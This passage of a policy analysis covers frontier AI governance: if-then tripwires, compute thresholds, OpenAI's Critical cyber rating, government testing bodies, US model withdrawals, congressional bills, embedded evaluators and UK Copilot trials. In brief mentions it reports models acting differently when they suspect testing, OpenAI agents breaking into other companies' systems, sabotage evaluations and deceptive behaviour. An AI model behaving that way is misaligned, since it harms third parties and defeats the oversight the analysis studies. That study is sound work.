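Scenarios are useful even without this mathematics, because writing one forces people to say how a policy would work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. It argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail this test, and that finding out why can improve them.

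A rule might give a state institute 60 days to test each new frontier model before release. If progress slows, the institute would have plenty of time between models. If progress continues and several companies each release a model every few months, the tests would overlap and a small team would fall behind. If progress accelerates, the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses for its own research and never releases, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. A short workshop could find both faults, and the drafters could then extend the rule to internal use and budget for several teams without having to agree on which scenario is most likely.

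Officials could test their plans against those of companies in the same way. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies state what they would do in the same set of scenarios. A public authority would compare the answers and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut a system down. Companies may resist because a written plan limits what they can do later, so the proposal includes rewards for good plans and financial penalties for firms that fail to follow their plans.

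It is less clear whether such exercises change what governments do. There is no well-documented case of a government changing an AI policy because a scenario exercise exposed a weakness. Some cases may have gone unrecorded, since a department has little reason to announce that it dropped a flawed proposal after a workshop.

The clearest examples come from other fields. The American government developed its list of emergency capabilities from scenarios, but it kept using the same mid-2000s scenarios long after the threats had changed. The Environment Agency changed the deadlines in London's flood plan and published the new ones, but it did so after a scheduled review of ten years of evidence, not after a scenario exercise.

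## Whether triggers can work in time

The emergency limits in the regret table would help only if a government noticed in time that progress was accelerating. If it noticed too late, it would have only the adaptive measures, which did much worse than strict limits in that scenario. Every policy triggered by a signal has this weakness, including the benefits agency's monthly error limit and the danger thresholds that AI companies set for their own models.

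### The if-then rule

Most triggers for frontier AI follow a format that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release, or even stop development, until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire.

The main example is a model that can coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. The model would reach the tripwire if it gave such a person more than, say, a 10% chance of success. Its developer would then have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this help and that terrorists couldn't steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire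 Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) listed six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect the capability next year will expect the safeguards then too, and those who think it will never arrive will expect the rule to require little more than some testing.

Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because the experiment would involve novices building real weapons. Testers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails those couldn't help much with building a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards begin when tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

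By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these lines. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

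California's SB 53, a successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their capability thresholds. The state can fine developers that break their own framework, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

If-then rules work poorly for harms that build up from many small events. If staff at a benefits agency slowly forget how to sort claims by hand, there may never be a month with an obvious failure that would trigger a rule.

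### What a trigger needs

Someone has to choose an indicator, set a threshold, take the measurement, prepare a response and have the power to impose it. Three triggers show how much these parts can differ:

| Part | Benefits agency's error limit | OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | EU threshold for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Serious errors in a monthly sample of 200 claims | Skill at finding and exploiting unknown security flaws | Computing operations used in training |
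| Threshold | Five errors | Success against many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help | 10^25 operations |
| Who measures | Caseworkers | OpenAI | The developer, which must notify the European Commission |
| Response | Staff take over the sorting | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports |
| Who can impose it | The agency's managers | OpenAI's leadership | The Commission, which can fine the developer |

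The agency's trigger is the best of the three because it counts actual errors and the staff already know how to respond. The other two have to warn of harm before it happens.

Measurement is a weak point for company triggers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their behavior in tests a less reliable guide to their behavior in real use.

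The response may need many parts to work at once. In the capability pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each independently had a 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 would be ready is 54%.

Companies can relax the rules they set for themselves. Karnofsky accepts that early voluntary commitments might need an escape clause, in case a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without those safeguards. This is understandable for a single company, but if every company has such a clause, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

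Setting the threshold is difficult too. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate.

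### Training compute as a threshold

Governments have often chosen an indicator that is much easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 covers models above 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

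A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, which is a major advantage over testing for dangerous capabilities. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, and each token of text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

which is just under the EU's threshold.

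But a compute threshold relies on a forecast, because it identifies dangerous models only if capability continues to depend mainly on the scale of training. DeepSeek's base model, whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet the model DeepSeek built on it was among the best in the world in early 2025.

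Later stages of training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it on problems with checkable answers or on a stronger model's output. Both laws count additional training by the developer towards the total compute. But an operation used on well-chosen problems may improve a model far more than one used on general text, so two models with the same total could differ widely in what they can do.

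Neither law counts the computation that a model uses when it runs. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as many. A model below the threshold that reasons at length could therefore solve harder problems than a model above the threshold that answers immediately.

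The threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more developers will be able to train ordinary models that exceed it, and regulators could spend much of their time on models that nobody considers dangerous.

The European Commission can change its threshold for stricter rules through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. It can also apply those rules to a particular model below the threshold, and an expert panel can alert it to such a model. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass as a new law. The European method is faster but gives officials more discretion, a trade-off that Winter and Bullock accept.

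Compute is a better guide to which models regulators should examine than to which ones they should restrict. SB 53 partly follows this approach. It uses a compute threshold to identify developers, whose published frameworks then address capabilities.

### How far AI moves during a delay

AI keeps improving between the day a trigger fires and the day the response takes effect. If this delay lasts L months and time horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) during it.

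Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. Over that period, time horizons would grow about sevenfold if they doubled every 196 days, which is slightly faster than the OECD's seven-month assumption. They would grow 32-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months (about 110 days), the rate reported from METR's November figures. Shortening the doubling time by only five more days, to 105, would raise the growth to 37-fold.

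The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded even that pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

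| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate) | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 196 days | 1.4-fold | 2.6-fold | 7-fold |
| 4.7 months (cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate) | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 14-fold |
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |

In November 2025, an official planning a cyber rule that would take effect 18 months later would have expected AI's cyber time horizon to grow about fivefold in the meantime. Three months later, an official planning the same delay would have expected 14-fold growth.

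A government can allow for the delay by setting the trigger lower, as Karnofsky's buffer does, but the size of the buffer depends on a forecast. Suppose a government needs 18 months to prepare controls and wants them in place before AI can complete software projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If AI's time horizon doubles every 196 days, the government should start preparing when the horizon reaches about 290 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the government should start at about 63 hours, which AI would reach around the end of January 2027.

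If the government chose 290 hours and progress continued at the faster rate, AI would reach 2,000 hours about ten months after the trigger fired, and the controls would be eight months late. If it chose 63 hours and progress was slow, the controls would take effect about 14 months early. With a trigger, a government doesn't have to predict when a danger will arrive, but it still has to predict how fast AI will improve while it prepares.

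Britain's national security risk assessment has a similar problem. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it excludes emerging risks more than two years away. If a response took 18 months to prepare, officials would have at most six months after the risk entered the assessment to agree on it in time.

### RAND's triggers in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues suggested that governments should revise plans based on slow progress if AI completes multi-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. By late 2026 AI was close to doing both.

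GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, or one working week. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the leading model will reach two weeks around March 2027. But that date assumes a 50% success rate, and RAND's trigger doesn't specify a rate. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, AI won't reach two weeks at 80% success until about November 2027. Someone could also argue that AI has already met the trigger, since a model with a one-week horizon will probably complete some two-week projects.

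Progress towards the research trigger is even harder to measure. The best evidence is METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In a very simple model, AI does a share s of the research instantly and everything else takes as long as before, so research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Under this model, a doubling of speed means that AI does 50% of the work, which is RAND's threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to 23% to 67%.

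The real share could be lower, because some of the increase had other causes, or higher, because AI's work also takes time. It also depends on whether people count hours, lines of code or decisions about what to try next. Sarma and colleagues recognise that AI companies are best placed to track this but that each has reasons not to share the results. A government using this trigger would therefore depend on data from the companies it might want to restrain.

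These problems are less serious because Sarma and colleagues want the triggers only to prompt a reassessment, not to stop AI development automatically. A review that starts a few months early does little harm. AI is near enough to both thresholds that a government whose plans assume slow progress should begin that review now.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

One important threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra and delayed its wider release because of its hacking skills (The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026)). The pause worked as a buffer because the company acted on early evidence that the model might be Critical, before confirming it.

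On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was still strengthening the security of its research systems and its monitoring of models. It was also responding to the July incident in which its agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI had written its rule for Critical models at least 16 months earlier, but it was still building some of the necessary protections after the warning came.

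On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which the company had never given to a model before. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger protections. The company had planned to limit the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The release came less than four weeks after the news of the pause. That could mean that OpenAI had prepared well and needed only to finish the work, or that it was hurrying to sell the model. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, but lets the company decide what is sufficient. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

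Independent evidence about the model's abilities came on 1 December, 89 days after the release. AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
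|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results don't mean that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test is therefore good evidence that the condition in OpenAI's rule was met, but it didn't measure whether the response the rule required was strong enough.

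It also shows how little warning an indicator can give. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the next major model succeeded every time. A government waiting for the success rate to reach 20% would have seen it jump from zero to 100%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". A better trigger would also use easier tests, so that officials could see models improving before they beat the hardest one.

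OpenAI's safeguards cover only its own models. Hospitals, power companies and government departments need better defences in case another developer releases a similar model with fewer restrictions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in December to reassess their resilience. A hospital might take six months to fix its network. AI's cyber time horizon would grow about 2.4-fold in that period if it doubled every 4.7 months, and newer models have already improved faster than that.

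### What an imperfect trigger can do

Some critics think the approach has already failed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines rules that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since met or nearly met all of its conditions, so the essay argues that companies should pause now. But these conditions were chosen with hindsight, and people in 2020 might have chosen others or asked for a milder response.

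The essay is right to warn that people get used to each new ability and then decide that the true threshold must be higher. Writing the rule down in advance makes it harder to raise the threshold unnoticed. RAND's researchers are sceptical of automatic triggers partly because no single AI milestone has changed policy dramatically, but most of those milestones had no rule attached. When OpenAI's model approached a threshold that did have one, the company paused some of its work within weeks.

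Other fields use prearranged rules for the same reason. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during one. Both arrangements let officials settle some questions before a crisis, though neither helps them predict one.

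Even a late trigger can save time if the government has prepared its response. Suppose a government with a law, a budget and a testing team already in place can respond in three months, while one that starts from nothing needs 18. If the prepared government's trigger fires six months late, its response takes effect after nine months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will have grown 5.7-fold when the prepared government's response takes effect and 32-fold when the unprepared government's does.

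Governments can also set lower thresholds for cheaper responses. If an outside test costs $2 million and halting a model's release costs $200 million, they can accept far more false alarms for the test. A low threshold could automatically require the developer to notify the government and allow the test. A higher one could require ministers to decide within, say, 30 days whether to halt the release, and to publish their reasons if they choose not to.

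## Whether governments have the staff, access and legal power to act

A government that wants to respond in three months instead of 18 needs skilled testers, access to the models, money, and the legal power to act on what the testers find. As of late 2026, no government has all four. Britain has an internationally respected testing institute with almost no power over the companies whose models it tests. The European Union has strong powers on paper. The United States forced a company to withdraw two leading models in June, but a former official complained that the government had never hired the experts to judge them.

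### The testing bodies

Britain founded its AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a research organisation, in 2023. The institute moved closer to the centre of government in July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed it. A new AI Taskforce that answers directly to him took over responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

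In October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million (about $161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is probably less than the cost of building one leading model. If a tester costs £200,000 a year, including computing, the money would pay for 600 years of one tester's work. It would last 12 years if progress slowed and the country needed 50 testers, but less than four months if progress accelerated and it needed 2,000.

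Money alone won't give the institute power over companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. A company could refuse to share a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model that the institute thought unsafe. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. Among them, the government has no statutory right to examine models, no power to halt a release and too little control over models that companies use only internally. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

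America's counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also tests models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading companies have joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that sees no need for a new law.

If Congress made the tests compulsory, their quality would be limited by the centre's staff and tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about one proposed testing requirement, and adds that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

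If five companies each release four models a year, and a team needs six weeks to test each one, the work takes 120 team-weeks a year, or roughly three teams. If each company releases a model every month, it takes 360 team-weeks, or roughly seven teams. Testing unreleased models would add work, but even twice as many teams would be a small agency by federal standards. The harder problem is probably hiring people whom the companies also want.

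The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office can demand documents from developers and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

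But the Act does not require developers to get approval before release. They must notify the Commission when a model passes the computing threshold, though a dangerous model could be on sale before anyone at the office has tested it.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Research and testing | Standards and testing | Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models |
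| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with each company | By agreement with each company | Developers must notify, but need no approval |
| If a model looks dangerous | It can warn ministers and the public | It can warn the Commerce Department, which has other powers | The Commission can order changes, a withdrawal or a fine |

None of these bodies can yet prove that a very capable model is safe. In a letter sent to Burnham on 29 November, AISI staff wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A larger staff could find more faults in a model, but finding no faults would still be weak evidence that it had none.

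### The American withdrawals of June 2026

The American government already had a power it could use quickly, although Congress had designed it for another purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but their attitude changed markedly after the announcement.

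In early June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a compulsory licence. Just Security argues that such a licence would have been unlawful, because the order invoked no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly have blocked it.

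On 12 June, before officials had put the order into effect, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the controls a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because a company that sells access online can't easily tell which customers are foreign.

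Two weeks later OpenAI came under pressure too. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the ban. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

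Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) likewise calls the result licensing in practice. Formally, a company may release a model without asking anyone, but the government has now taken two models off the market and restricted a third within a month, so releasing one without asking first would be a large commercial risk.

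An ordinary licensing law would also tell a company what it had to prove, how long officials had to decide and where it could appeal. Without published criteria, the developer of the next model has to guess what officials will require. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based," PYMNTS reported. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. That is slightly overstated, because CAISI had been testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since 2024. But testing a model's abilities doesn't by itself give officials a rule for deciding which abilities are too dangerous.

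The episode is good evidence that governments can sometimes act quickly enough to matter. It also shows the drawbacks of using a legal power designed for another purpose. Export controls restrict the use of a technology abroad or by foreigners. They do much less to restrict an American criminal with a subscription, or a company that uses a dangerous model for its own research.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department imposed its ban. The two may be unrelated, but the secrecy around the decision leaves outsiders with no criteria for checking. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. That is a strong argument against powers like the one the government used in June, but a weaker one against a statute with published tests and a right of appeal, because a company could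 at least cite those tests in court.

Stratfor's analysts worried instead that such restrictions would slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A 19-day withdrawal uses up little of the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. But unpredictable delays to every major release could seriously reduce that lead, and companies might respond by keeping their best models for internal use.

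### Three bills in Congress

Only Congress can give officials a lasting power designed for governing frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three would go further than most existing rules, which mainly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around requiring such frameworks.

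| Proposal | Distinctive power | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government can suspend a model's development or deployment | The model goes ahead unless officials act |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators can look for more evidence inside the company |

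The FRONTIER Act has the longest history, having begun as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

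The July version would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it easier to pass and quicker to adapt. But unless the regulator published its own tests, a company whose model the government suspended might find it as hard as Anthropic did in June to know what it had done wrong.

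Some of the bill's supporters want independent verifiers to do much of the oversight. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better than fixed rules. A market could grow faster than a government department. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers will have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would then need enough experts of its own to check the verifiers' work.

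Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act avoids that problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot release an advanced model until officials approve it. But if AISI is right about the limits of today's methods, no developer can prove that a much more capable model is safe. Officials would have to refuse every such model or approve some on judgement, and approval might reassure the public more than it should.

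The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most information, because government evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, so OpenAI might have had to compensate the companies that its agents broke into in July. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability is what gives a company's other duties consequences, but is also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. The draft's power to limit the growth of capabilities resembles part of Amodei's outline.

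If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, its 18-month delay would mean most of the measures took effect in September 2028. An approval law could legally take effect sooner, but a regulator without trained reviewers would leave companies waiting or approve models it hadn't examined. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model probably needs the least preparation, because officials would use it only when something looked wrong. Any of the bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

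### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Companies have meanwhile begun to give outsiders access by agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

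*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is partly misleading. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. METR's staff have more freedom in one respect, since METR can publish its conclusions and bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

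How much a redaction matters depends on what the evaluator is allowed to say about it. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, and METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its published review, so readers could learn something from an outsider about what the company had left out. Redactions were a bigger problem in METR's October study of AI research at Anthropic, because they left readers with a conclusion they could not check.

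That case came up in the British Parliament on 30 November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the labs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked him whether the companies would really accept outside scrutiny after Anthropic had redacted so much. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied that some people in the industry were themselves worried about the lack of guardrails and thought governments needed to intervene.

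Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the evidence could help competitors. This is plausible, and it justifies withholding the evidence from rivals, but not from a regulator with a duty of secrecy. Governments already see confidential details of new drugs and aircraft on those terms. A law could give officials the full report while letting companies keep trade secrets from the public. Neither company's agreement guarantees that officials will get the full report.

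Evaluators also need funding and security of their own. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, equal to 44% of the extra money that Britain promised AISI. It also disclosed two security incidents, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and a later one in which attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but employee-like access to unreleased models will make it a more attractive target.

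METR also works inside both companies, which makes good use of scarce experts and lets them compare the two. But if METR's methods miss a danger at one company, they will probably miss it at the other.

### Whether governments can keep pace

Many experts doubt that governments will manage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published on 30 July 2026, reports what foreign policy experts expect by 2035:

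| Expectation for 2035 | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Domestic institutions such as regulators and courts keep up with AI | 5% |
| AI governance is fragmented | More than 80% |
| Nonstate actors gain leverage over the state | 75% |
| Frontier AI labs are the most powerful nonstate actors | Almost 70% |
| A few actors control the ability to develop frontier AI | 46% |
| That ability has spread to dozens of states and nonstate actors | 54% |

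These forecasts come from foreign policy specialists, who may know a lot about treaties and much less about testing models. They cover the next nine years, and forecasters have done badly on AI over much shorter periods. The near-agreement on the first line is still striking, because the same people disagreed about most other things.

Regulators need to examine each important model before it does serious harm, which may not require them to improve as fast as the models do. A few well-equipped teams could probably do this while there are only about five companies to watch. The experts split almost evenly on whether the number will stay that small. If dozens of developers can build frontier models in 2035, some of them abroad and some criminal, inspectors inside a handful of American companies will miss most of the danger.

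Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are getting closer to the frontier in hacking. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the smaller gap holds, an ability that regulators restrict when it first appears in a closed model could be free to download about seven months later.

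Officials would then need the capacity to defend their own systems more than to inspect laboratories. Burnham told Parliament there was evidence that AI had assisted a late-November cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which pays the country's benefits. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder for signs of AI, but probably not all of it.

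People who reject this pessimism reply that governments can choose to fund capacity and legislate for it. The past three years give them some support. Britain built an internationally recognised testing institute from nothing and could expand it in a single budget. The EU gave itself the power to recall a model. The United States took two models off the market less than two weeks after signing an order that relied on voluntary cooperation.

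More money does less to reduce delays. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete can double in the five months AISI needed to build its hardest test, so testers have to design tests well beyond what today's models can do. Money lets an institute build several tests at once, but it can't make any one of them ready immediately. It also can't quickly produce the science needed to prove that a model is safe, which is still missing.

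Governments may also make the choice only after something goes wrong. More than 70% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. A government that waits for an accident before hiring staff and drafting rules will have to improvise in the meantime. American officials had to improvise in June, even though no accident had occurred.

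The reply therefore seems mostly right for the United States, which is home to the leading companies and could afford any plausible number of testers, but it is only partly right for Britain. The committee points out that most developers of advanced models are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could bar an untested model from the British market, but British users would then lose its benefits, and a company in California could still train it. Burnham therefore hopes for a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The experts in the survey thought binding rules were most likely to come from a deal between the United States and China, which would leave most other countries, including Britain, with little influence.

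## What government use of AI has delivered

Governments can buy AI without new powers over the companies that make it, and most have already done so. In the published evaluations, staff mostly like the tools and believe they save time, but few evaluators have measured whether the public gets a better service.

### The British Copilot trials

In the largest British trial, 20,000 officials in 12 organisations had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, from October to December 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

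Near the end of the Copilot trial, users estimated how much time it saved them each day by choosing from a list of ranges, and nobody timed their work. Analysts averaged the midpoints of the ranges, counting the top answer as 60 minutes. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving. 7,115 people replied, and if everyone else saved nothing, the average across all licence holders falls to about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, because around 80% of licence holders were using Copilot in any given month. But the people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than the rest, since only 2% of them had never used it.

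The Department for Business and Trade studied the use of its own 1,000 Copilot licences more closely. For one week, 300 users kept diaries of each task they did with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. Analysts then counted the time as a loss if the user had thrown the result away, or had done the task only because Copilot was there. With this adjustment, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours a task to 36 minutes, and generating an image went from saving an hour and a half to losing half an hour.

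The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives these averages, with accuracy marked out of 5:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
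| Summarising reports | 12m 37s | 41m 34s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7m 30s | 7m 43s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10m 47s | 18m 30s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25m 1s | 20m 33s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Participants' diaries recorded time savings from Copilot on data analysis, but when people were observed doing it, those with Copilot were slower and less accurate than those without. Only eleven people were observed, far too few for a firm conclusion, and those with Copilot may have been worse at Excel to begin with.

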